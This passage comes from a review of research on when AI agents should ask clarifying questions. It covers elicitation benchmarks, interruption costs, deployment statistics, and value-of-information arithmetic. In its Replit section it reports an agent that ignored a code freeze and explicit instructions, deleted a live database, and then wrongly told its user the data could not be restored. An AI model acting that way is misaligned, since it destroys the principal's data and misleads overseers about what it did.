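The number of questions a model asked did not reliably show how much it learned. GPT-5.2 nearly always asked as many questions as the limit allowed, yet found fewer than one hidden requirement per interview. When it reasoned first, it asked less than half as many questions and found almost as many requirements, so most of the extra questions had been wasted. DeepSeek V3.2 also asked about half as many questions when it reasoned first, but it found considerably fewer requirements because it stopped sooner. A fixed limit on questions would therefore suit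 one of these models but hurt the other.

Almost all the models found less than 1 percent of the requirements about the site's appearance. Customers seldom think to mention a colour scheme, and the models apparently didn't ask about it. DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly half of the requirements of the other two kinds, so the gap comes more from which topics it asked about than from a general inability to ask questions.

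Jin and colleagues also sorted the questions by purpose. A question "clarifies" if it returns to something the customer has already said, and "probes" if it asks for new or more detailed information. (Both are clarifying questions in the wider sense.) All seven models probed far more often than they clarified. When they asked immediately, 22 to 51 percent of their probing questions uncovered a hidden requirement, compared with 4 to 29 percent of their questions about earlier remarks.

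The test can't really support the researchers' conclusion that models have trouble asking precise questions about what a customer has said. The hidden requirements were details that the researchers had left out, so exploring new topics was the right way to find them. A question that clarified an ambiguous word would earn nothing unless it also revealed a missing detail. The paper also reports far fewer questions than the lengths of its interviews imply, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

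### Giving the model a list of topics

In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) then built an interviewer called OntoAgent, which works from a three-level list of topics. For a website, the top level consists of interaction, content and style. Under interaction there might be a topic such as search, and under search, details such as how users can filter and sort the results. People supplied the top level, and a language model filled in the rest from descriptions of other websites.

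Before the interview, OntoAgent ranks the topics by how closely they relate to the customer's description. After every answer, it ranks them again and asks about the most promising one. If the customer doesn't want people to log in, it drops every question about logging in. After several fruitless questions in one area, it asks whether the customer has any other requirements there and moves on if the answer is no.

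The researchers compared it with interviewers from two projects published in 2025. The first is a chatbot called LLMREI. Its short version prompts a model to act as a professional interviewer and ask one focused question at a time, and its long version adds detailed guidelines and procedures. The second project, by Shen and colleagues, generates better follow-up questions by giving a model the customer's last remark and a description of a mistake that interviewers make. Some teachers train analysts in a similar way. Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2019), for instance, studied how students learn to interview from common mistakes.

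All the interviewers in the table faced the simulated user and the 101 websites from ReqElicitGym.

| Interviewer | Hidden requirements found | Style requirements found | Score for useful questions early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asking immediately | 13% | under 1% | 0.09 |
| Model reasoning first | 8% | under 1% | 0.19 |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 5% | 0.09 |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 9% | 0.49 |
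| Prompt based on interviewers' mistakes | 52% | 17% | 0.48 |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 55% | 0.59 |

The last column needs some explanation. If question number *i* uncovers a hidden requirement, it earns

1 / log₂(*i* + 1)

points, which is 1 for the first question, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible for an interview of that length. Suppose an interviewer asks four questions about a site with six hidden requirements, and two of the questions succeed. The score is 0.64 if they are the first two and 0.36 if they are the last two. But an interviewer who asks one good question and stops gets a perfect 1, with five requirements still hidden. The score measures the order of the questions and says nothing about whether the interviewer asked enough.

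The two versions of LLMREI found about the same number of requirements, but the long prompt delayed the useful questions. In OntoAgent, the largest gain came from adding the list to a plain model, which raised the share of requirements found from 13 to 41 percent. The share rose to 58 percent when the topics were ranked beforehand, to 64 percent when they were ranked again after each answer, and to 69 percent when unneeded topics were dropped. The method worked with six other models, which found between 55 and 68 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 found 8 percent by itself and 63 percent with the list.

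Some of this improvement comes from how closely OntoAgent's list matches the test. The three areas at the top of the list are the three kinds of hidden requirement in ReqElicitGym, which the same research group created. The websites used to fill in the list came from the same collection as those in the test, although the two sets did not overlap. OntoAgent was therefore set up to ask about style, where it gained most. A list made for one kind of project would probably help less with an unforeseen one.

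When the researchers lengthened the list by drawing on more websites, it uncovered slightly more requirements at first, but with the largest set of websites the useful questions came later.

In a trial of OntoAgent, six students with a background in software engineering played the customer for a hair salon and a ski resort and rated four interviewers from 1 to 7. For how well each drew out requirements, they gave OntoAgent 5.87 and the prompt based on mistakes 5.11. They rated LLMREI's long prompt much lower for efficiency than its short one (3.26 against 4.92), which agrees with the simulated results. An earlier trial of LLMREI also used students, in two scenarios. These trials suggest that the interviewers can hold a reasonable conversation with a person, but ratings don't show how many requirements they missed.

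### From an interview to an interruption

None of these studies tested questions that interrupt a task. An analyst's customer has agreed to spend half an hour answering questions, but the manager who told an agent to remove old accounts has not, and may be busy. In ReqElicitGym, an irrelevant question uses up a turn but doesn't annoy anyone, and every hidden requirement counts the same, whether it concerns the colour of a button or how the site works.

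A list of topics would probably help an agent too, but the agent should work through most of it without asking anyone. For a database migration, the list might include the retention period, legal holds, unpaid balances, backups and who else uses the records. The agent can look up some of the answers in the company's files, skip topics that make no difference to this job, and ask the manager only about what is left. Checking an instruction against a list can also help the agent notice something that the wording gave it no reason to doubt.

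The order of the questions is harder to transfer. Analysts and OntoAgent can choose each question based on the last answer. An agent that interrupts somebody may get only one reply, perhaps hours later, so it has to put several questions in one message or choose the most important. It can still begin with a question whose answer might make others unnecessary. If the manager says that "old" means closed, the agent no longer needs to know how many months of inactivity count. It should also favour questions whose answers affect the most work, which OntoAgent's ranking by relevance doesn't take into account.

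An agent can easily reread a conversation too, but it needs to sort the questions that result. In the study with 42 students, the two listeners together added roughly 11 questions to each interview. Sending all of them to a busy manager would misuse the method, so an agent could first check whether the answer to any of them would change what it is about to do.

That also suggests a different test for when to stop asking. An analyst often has to decide whether the requirements are complete enough for the whole project. An agent only has to know enough for its next step, provided it can ask again later. It can list the idle accounts while several questions are still unanswered, and it needs fewer answers before archiving them than before deleting them.

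## What does a question cost the person, and what can replace it?

A question that takes ten seconds to answer can take up more than ten seconds of a person's time, because they have to stop what they are doing and then find their place again. Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence that interruptions annoy and stress people than that they slow them down, and the annoyance depends heavily on timing. An agent can avoid some interruptions by showing a draft or stating an assumption, but both rely on the person to check the work, and people often miss errors.

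### Interruptions in the laboratory

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students who were editing a document, summarizing a video or searching the web for a publication. A news story filled the screen, and the student had to choose a title for it before continuing. To predict the best and worst moments to interrupt, the researchers had shown recordings of the tasks to 25 other people, who noted where one step ended and the next began. The predicted best moments were between steps that most viewers recognized, such as just after the student had corrected a spelling mistake, and the predicted worst were in the middle of a step, such as while the student was typing the correction.

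Students rated their annoyance 56 percent higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49 percent higher. Interruptions at random moments were 43 percent more annoying than those at the best ones. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took, although the tasks were long enough to hide a difference of a few seconds. The sample was small. One of the worst moments was also in the middle of the video, when the news story covered it as it played. That would annoy almost anyone, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary office work.

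In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke varied the topic of the interruption instead of its timing. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager returning from vacation to a full inbox. In two of the three rounds, someone playing their supervisor contacted them by telephone or instant message about every two minutes. The questions were about staff matters in one round and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

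| Average result | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People finished the emails faster when the supervisor interrupted them, and they made no more errors. These times exclude the interruptions themselves, so the whole job may not have gone faster. The researchers think people sped up, and wrote slightly less, to make up for the time they expected to lose. Working this way left them more stressed after only about 20 minutes.

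Related questions were about as stressful as unrelated ones. An agent therefore can't assume that its question won't be stressful just because it concerns the principal's own business. The comparison isn't perfect, since the supervisor's questions didn't help with the emails, while a clarifying question helps the principal get the right result.

Interruptions may take up more of a person's time when the work is harder to resume. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on architecture or security.

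### Programming assistants that interrupt

Two recent trials tested programming assistants that offer help before the programmer asks for it. Most of the assistants' messages were suggestions, so the trials are better evidence about when to interrupt than about which questions are worth asking.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers doing their normal work over five days. The assistant offered suggestions after a developer committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), rejected an edit by the AI, or gave the AI an ambiguous instruction.

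| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | – | – |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% | – |
| After an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% | 31% |

One developer likened the offers that followed a rejected edit to advertising. Offers after a commit did better, probably because developers had finished a piece of work and were ready to review it. Few offers followed an ambiguous instruction, but developers dismissed less than a quarter of those. Just after giving an instruction, people still have the job in mind and haven't yet turned to something else, so a question may disrupt them less then. Information about the goal is also most useful to the agent at that point, judging by the experiments on late information.

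In the second trial, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers use three versions of an assistant. The first mostly waited for the programmer to ask. The second acted on its own initiative, and the third did too, but showed where in the code it was working. Programmers took an average of 35 seconds to make sense of a response from the first version and about 20 seconds with the other two. But they rated the disruption at 1.6 out of 7 for the first version, 4.6 for the second and 3.8 for the third.

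Programmers who stopped typing were often thinking hard about a problem, but the assistant sometimes mistook these pauses for spare attention and stepped in. An agent that sees no activity from its principal likewise can't tell whether the principal is free, concentrating or out of the room.

An agent can leave a message for the principal to read between tasks, rather than requiring an immediate answer as the news story and the supervisor did. This is less disruptive for the person, but the job may have to wait.

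### Answering questions can make people less careful

People who have answered a few questions may feel that the assistant understands them and check its work less closely. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or arranging a dinner. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got an answer immediately.

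Every participant had a list of fixed requirements on the screen. One of the three answers met all of them, and each of the other two broke one. For example, an answer might propose installing the lock in two weeks when the requirement was one week. The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. They had checked each paragraph, so they knew where the errors were.

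| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose error the person pointed out | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant, although they didn't report trusting it more.

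The people who were asked about their preferences had good reason to accept more answers, because the answers they got matched what they had just said they wanted, while the other group got options that the researchers had picked at random. Someone who wanted to install a lock themselves might reject an answer that sent a technician, even if it met every requirement. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer.

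People were also more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of those answers unchanged, compared with 43 percent when the assistant hadn't asked about the topic. When it had asked, the part of the answer on that topic followed the person's stated preference, which may have made that whole part look right.

This matters for an agent that asks a question and then shows a draft. If the manager explains that "old" means inactive and then receives a list of inactive accounts, they may see that the agent followed the answer and approve the list without noticing that it includes accounts under a legal hold. The agent could reduce this risk by pointing out what the manager's answer did not settle.

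### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how often agents ask in everyday use. The company studied its programming agent, Claude Code, and individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It used Claude to classify the records because privacy rules kept its researchers from reading them.

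In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of when it is uncertain, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, could also affect the figures.

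These were the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped by itself:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was clearly about what the user meant, and almost as many were requests for permission. Asking the user to choose between approaches can reveal what they want, but it can also leave them with a technical decision they have no view on. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). An earlier question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but the data don't show how many.

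People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar span, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from about 5 percent to about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch for trouble. They may also be attempting harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

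Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to make public. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, far less often than the researchers had expected from Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, whereas in Anthropic's data it asked more often than users interrupted. These programmers had chosen to use a particular logging tool and may not be typical, but the contrast shows that the balance between questions and interruptions isn't a fixed property of the agent.

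Users objected in about half of all turns, counting corrections and complaints as well as interruptions. Correcting finished work also takes time, so an agent that seldom asks questions doesn't necessarily save its user time.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents and judged 0.8 percent to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would interrupt about 8 times in 1,000 actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one, but they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. The 0.8 percent figure is also uncertain because Claude judged each action from limited context and couldn't always tell real work from tests.

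### What a draft can reveal

Analysts have long used prototypes to learn what customers want. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) describes an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which seven teams developed the same small program, of 2,000 to 4,000 instructions. Four teams wrote specifications first, and three built prototypes.

The finished programs performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40 percent less code and needed about 45 percent less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but had somewhat weaker functionality and error handling. The teams that wrote specifications produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

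The experiment had only three teams on one side and four on the other, so one very good or very bad team could have changed the result considerably. It also compared prototypes with written specifications, not with questions. It suggests that trying something out helps people make a program pleasant to use, while planning on paper helps them make the parts fit together. According to Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), most later writers agreed that the right mixture of the two depends on the situation, but few explained how to choose it.

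A draft can help people who would struggle to answer a question. Defining "old" requires the manager to imagine every kind of customer the rule will affect, whereas with a list of accounts they only have to recognize a name that doesn't belong, such as the large customer mentioned earlier who buys only once every three years.

This works only if the draft is written in terms the principal understands. The manager could probably judge a list of company names and last purchase dates, but perhaps not the database command that would archive those accounts. If the list is long, the agent could show the borderline cases first, such as the largest customers and the accounts that only just qualify.

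Asking is still better than drafting when one short answer would settle the matter and the draft would take a lot of work. If a 60-page report depends on which of two countries' tax rules to use, the agent should ask which country the principal has in mind before writing it.

### When a stated assumption or a reversible step is enough

A stated assumption is less work for the principal than a question, because the principal doesn't have to reply if the guess is right. Whether it can replace the question depends largely on when the principal reads it. "I have given the figures in euros" is enough in a report the principal is about to read, but not if the agent has already sent the report to 500 customers.

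The agent should put the assumption where the principal will see it before relying on the work. A note at the end of a long log of completed steps shows that the agent disclosed the guess, but does little to help the manager correct it. Naming the alternative, as in "inactive for two years, not closed", also helps, because the manager may not otherwise realize there was a choice.

An agent can postpone a question until somebody has time for it by taking a reversible step first. It could archive the accounts now and ask in a month whether to delete them. By then, staff may have discovered that they need some of the records. The delay also gives people other than the manager a chance to object.

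However, restoring the data doesn't always undo the effects. A customer may be unable to log in or may miss a delivery before their account is restored. So the agent has to consider what will happen while accounts are archived, as well as whether it can restore them. It could archive ten accounts first and check that it can restore them before archiving thousands.

### Where drafts fail

A draft shows the results of the agent's choices but can hide the choices. If the manager meant closed accounts and the agent lists idle ones, the manager may spot an idle account that should stay, but it is much harder to notice that recently closed accounts are missing from the list.

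Plans can also hide choices. In a user study for *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), programmers had to restrict which academic papers each user of a website could see, but the task didn't say who should be allowed to see what. An agent's plan for this job might have a dozen sensible steps, one of which includes a rule about who may see a paper. A programmer who approves the plan also approves the rule, perhaps without having thought about it. The agent can make such a choice visible by listing it separately from the steps.

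Reviewers may also approve a draft they haven't checked well. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered no questions still accepted 39 percent of the faulty answers unchanged, although each answer was only about 200 words long and the requirements were next to it. People who later said they had suspected a problem but hadn't identified it had accepted the faulty paragraph 90 percent of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing.

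Some errors are especially hard to find because people have to open the source and compare it with the answer. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified an answer that broke a stated requirement, but only one identified an answer that contradicted its own source. A manager reading the list of accounts would likewise have to open the customer records to discover that the agent had misread a date.

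A draft may also leave out effects elsewhere. The list of accounts doesn't show that the billing system looks up customers in the same database, or that archiving an account sends the customer a farewell email. The manager could check every name correctly and still approve a harmful change. For changes like this, a trial on a copy of the system would reveal more than a list, if the copy includes the connections that matter.

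### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies' guidance combines questions with these substitutes. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should weigh the risk of a wrong guess against the time a question would take the user, and agree with the user in advance on how far it may go without checking back.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also warns that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It says Claude should look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

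The two documents largely agree, but OpenAI's gives more worked examples and relies more on settling the limits at the start. Anthropic's puts more weight on the moment before a destructive step, which could protect a principal who forgot to set a limit. Neither gives a figure for how uncertain a model must be before it asks, so the model has to judge each case.

Neither approach helps if the agent doesn't notice that its interpretation is doubtful or that a step is destructive. A limit agreed at the start helps only if the agent stays within it.

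### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent was made by Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing it. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was using the agent and documented the episode in public posts as it happened.

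Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes to the program, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the data. When Lemkin asked what had happened, it replied that it had seen empty results from the database and had acted without permission. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

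Lemkin had clearly refused the agent permission, so it would have learned nothing new by asking him to clarify the freeze. Asking for permission would have given him a chance to refuse again. The agent may also have misunderstood the state of the database, but it could have investigated that without changing anything.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent might delete something it wrongly believes it can restore. A rule that lets agents take reversible steps without asking therefore needs a reliable way to establish which steps are reversible.

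Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The separation doesn't depend on the agent's judgment about when to ask, because an agent working on the development database has no access to the live one.

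## Can the value of a question be calculated?

Decision theorists can calculate the value of a question if they know what an instruction might mean, how likely each meaning is and how bad each mistake would be. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The arithmetic for the manager's order takes only a few lines, but finding the right numbers is much harder, and fairly small changes to them can determine whether the agent should ask.

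### The formula

Let θ stand for something the principal might mean, b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives to that meaning, and U(θ, a) for how good the result of action *a* would be if the principal meant θ. This notation follows Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who built an agent that works this way. If the agent acts without asking, the best result it can expect is

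V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

In other words, it works out the average result of each action and picks the action with the highest average.

Suppose it asks a question *q* first. An answer *y* changes its probabilities from b to b_y, and it can then choose the best action for the new probabilities. It doesn't know beforehand which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible ones:

V_after(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y)

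The value of information is the difference between the two, and the agent should ask if this is more than *c*, the cost of the question:

VoI(q) = V_after(q) − V(b) > c

If the agent's probabilities are right, VoI(q) can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It is zero if no answer would change what the agent does.

### The customer accounts in minutes

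Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the manager means inactive accounts and a 20 percent chance that the manager means closed ones. Asking takes 5 minutes of the manager's time and always reveals which accounts the manager means. If the agent archives the wrong accounts, restoring them takes somebody 15 minutes.

Acting on the best guess then loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes on average. An answer would prevent that loss, so the question is worth 3 minutes. Asking takes 5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

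Now suppose the agent will delete the accounts, and a wrong guess would take 600 minutes to fix by rebuilding records from invoices and old emails. The question is worth 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes, so the agent should ask.

If *p* is the chance that the best guess is wrong and *L* is the cost of a wrong guess, the question is worth pL. The agent breaks even when

p = c / L

This is 5/15, or 33 percent, for archiving and 5/600, or 0.8 percent, for deleting. The agent is equally unsure about "old" in both cases, so a rule based only on its confidence can't handle both well. If it asks whenever it is less than 90 percent sure, it will bother the manager before a harmless archiving job. If it later becomes 95 percent sure, it will delete accounts without asking, even though the question is still worth 30 minutes.

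Managers don't always give useful answers. If an answer settles the matter only 70 percent of the time and is otherwise useless, the question is worth 2.1 minutes before archiving and 84 minutes before deleting. The break-even chance of error rises to 48 percent for archiving and 1.2 percent for deleting, but the agent's decisions stay the same.

A misleading answer is much worse than an empty one. Suppose the manager always replies but names the wrong meaning 30 percent of the time, perhaps after misreading the question. If the reply is "closed", the chance that the manager really means closed accounts rises from 20 percent to only 37 percent:

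0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

"Inactive" is still the better guess whatever the reply, so the agent would act the same way and the question has no value, even when the agent is about to delete the accounts. The agent would do better to archive them or show the manager a list.

### How the cost of late discovery changes the answer

The figure of 15 minutes applies only if somebody notices the mistake straight away. The table shows what happens if the time lost grows before anyone notices, using three ratios from research on the delayed issue effect. As before, the chance of error is 20 percent, a question takes 5 minutes and the answer is perfect.

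| Growth in the cost of a mistake | Cost of a wrong guess | Value of the question | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 33% |
| 1.85 times (Menzies and colleagues, system test) | 28 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 18% |
| 5 times (Boehm and Basili, small systems) | 75 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.7% |
| 100 times (Boehm, large projects) | 1,500 minutes | 300 minutes | 0.3% |

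A 1.85-fold increase is just enough to make the agent ask. If only 70 percent of answers help, the question is worth 3.9 minutes and the agent goes ahead without asking.

The choice of ratio matters most when an agent is fairly confident. With a 5 percent chance of error, the question is worth 1.4 minutes at Menzies' ratio and 75 minutes at Boehm's. Using the same formula, someone who believes Boehm's curve will design an agent that asks about nearly every doubt, while someone who believes the newer data will let it guess unless its chance of being wrong is at least 18 percent. Both ratios come from software projects, so they may not hold for a customer database.

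The same arithmetic applies to stating an assumption. Suppose the manager needs one minute to read it and corrects any wrong guess immediately. The expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 minutes, compared with 5 for asking and 5.6 for guessing silently if the error is found at the later stage. Stating the assumption is therefore fastest, but only if the manager reads it carefully. If the manager overlooks half of the wrong guesses, the expected time rises to 5.3 minutes and asking becomes slightly better.

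### When to do nothing

An agent may also have the option of doing nothing. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research included this option in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

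Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G*, and let u(A, G) be the value of acting when they do and u(A, ¬G) the value of acting when they don't. The expected value of acting is

p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

Horvitz writes similar expressions for asking and for doing nothing. Each is a straight line on a graph with *p* along the bottom, and the best option at any value of *p* is the one with the highest line. The lines typically cross at two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

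For example, suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The assistant should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20 percent, ask if it is between 20 and 80 percent, and open the calendar if it is above 80 percent. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the assistant should ask only between 40 and 60 percent. If asking is worth less than 0.5, it should never ask.

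The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the assistant fails to help. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves. It could also offer a less precise service that was more likely to be right, such as showing the whole week when it couldn't tell which day a message referred to.

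The agent with the customer accounts can apply the thresholds to each account, and then needs to ask only about those that are old on one reading but not the other. One answer settles all of these, so the agent should compare the 5 minutes with the total loss from getting them wrong, not the loss from a mistake about one account.

### An informative question can be useless

Some methods choose the question that removes the most uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matters. Suppose an agent has no idea whether the manager wants the archive as one compressed file or as a separate table, and a wrong choice would waste a minute. It also estimates a 5 percent chance that some of the accounts it is about to delete are under a legal hold, in which case deleting them would waste 600 minutes.

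Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. The answer about the file format would supply 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no answer can, and the answer about the legal hold would supply an average of 0.29 bits. But asking about the file format is worth half a minute, while asking about the legal hold is worth 30 minutes, so an agent that prefers the most informative question will choose the less valuable one.

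Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose questions by their expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(before) − average of H(after each answer)

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If all possible solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. In one version of the game 20 Questions, a language model lists 20 animals that fit what it knows so far and writes five possible questions. It answers each question for each animal, then asks the question that divides the list most evenly.

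The researchers tested this method on 15 animals, with ten questions per game. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini found the right animal sooner with it than when they wrote a single question each turn or picked the best of five by their own judgment. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model. The method also raised the share of correct programs in a coding experiment where the questions were test cases.

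All wrong guesses are equally bad in this game, so an informative question is usually a useful one too. That isn't true when an agent works on a customer database, where acting on the wrong interpretation of a request may waste a minute or destroy records. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for asking in their formula, but they give every question the same penalty in their experiments and don't settle how an agent should decide when to stop asking.

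*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) describes an earlier system that scored questions about technical help requests on the StackExchange websites by how useful the answers would be. In one example, a user can't configure a setting on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. A good question is which version of Ubuntu they have, because they can answer it and the answer will probably help. A question about their wifi card is bad because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have one exact version is also bad because "no" would reveal very little.

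The researchers trained a neural network on 77,097 posts, each with a clarifying question and its answer, and had it rank ten candidate questions for a post *p* by

Σₐ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

where P is the probability of getting answer *a* and U is how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. They could leave out the value of acting without an answer because it is the same for every question about a given post. That is enough to rank the questions but not to decide whether to ask any of them.

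The system learned what "more complete" meant from the questions that people had asked. Its training data labelled the real question and answer as useful and nine others, taken from similar posts, as useless. It therefore learned to predict which question people would ask, and nobody measured whether the answer helped to solve the problem. The training examples were also unreliable, because some of the questions labelled useless were good.

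Ten experts, working in pairs, judged questions for 500 posts. The network matched their choices more often than simpler systems did. The experts seldom agreed with each other about the single best question (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed much more about which questions were acceptable (0.58). Several questions are often about equally good, so an agent may gain little by searching for the best one.

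### An agent that calculates before asking

Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate every part of the value-of-information formula except the costs and benefits. At each turn, the agent

1. gives a probability to each thing the user might want;
2. writes a few questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers;
3. predicts how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change after hearing it;
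4. works out how much each question would improve the expected result, and subtracts the cost of asking;
5. asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

They tested it with a GPT model and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The agent had to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 medical conditions, pick the flight a user would prefer after seeing five of their earlier choices, and buy a product from an incomplete description. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10.

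In one pair of games, the value-of-information agent asked more questions in the diagnosis, where the stakes were higher, than in the animal game. After nine questions in the diagnosis, it was 90 percent confident in a wrong answer. An agent with a 90 percent confidence threshold would have stopped there. The value-of-information agent continued because it expected another question to add 0.7 points, against a penalty of 0.05 for asking, and it reached the correct diagnosis after 13 questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right animal, though it was only 55 percent confident. The agent with the threshold went on to 17. The researchers picked these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often this happens.

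The researchers also compared the value-of-information agent with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, asked until they reached a certain level of confidence, decided for themselves whether to ask, or never asked. They tried various settings for these alternatives and used the best one in each condition. By their count, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows its results with Gemini on the animal and medical games combined, at five levels of penalty per question.

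| Cost of a question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The agent lost at the two highest penalties per question. At 0.20, it would have done better by never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities would expect to gain from every question it asked, so this one probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The count of 18 may also be slightly too high. With the GPT model and a penalty of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 on the same games, compared with 14.14 for the value-of-information agent.

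Still, the agent did well across quite different tasks, while the best confidence threshold changed with the task and the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free" because nobody has to tune such a threshold. But they had to tell the agent that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal, how large the penalty for a question was, and which animals and conditions were possible. They also used the same values to score it, so it could not be wrong about the stakes. The manager's agent has none of this information, so it would have to estimate for itself that deleting the wrong accounts would lose 600 minutes.

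These numbers are at least easier to discuss than a confidence threshold. A manager may have no opinion on whether an agent should be 85 or 90 percent sure, but can probably say whether losing a customer's record is worse than answering ten questions.

### Measuring which facts matter

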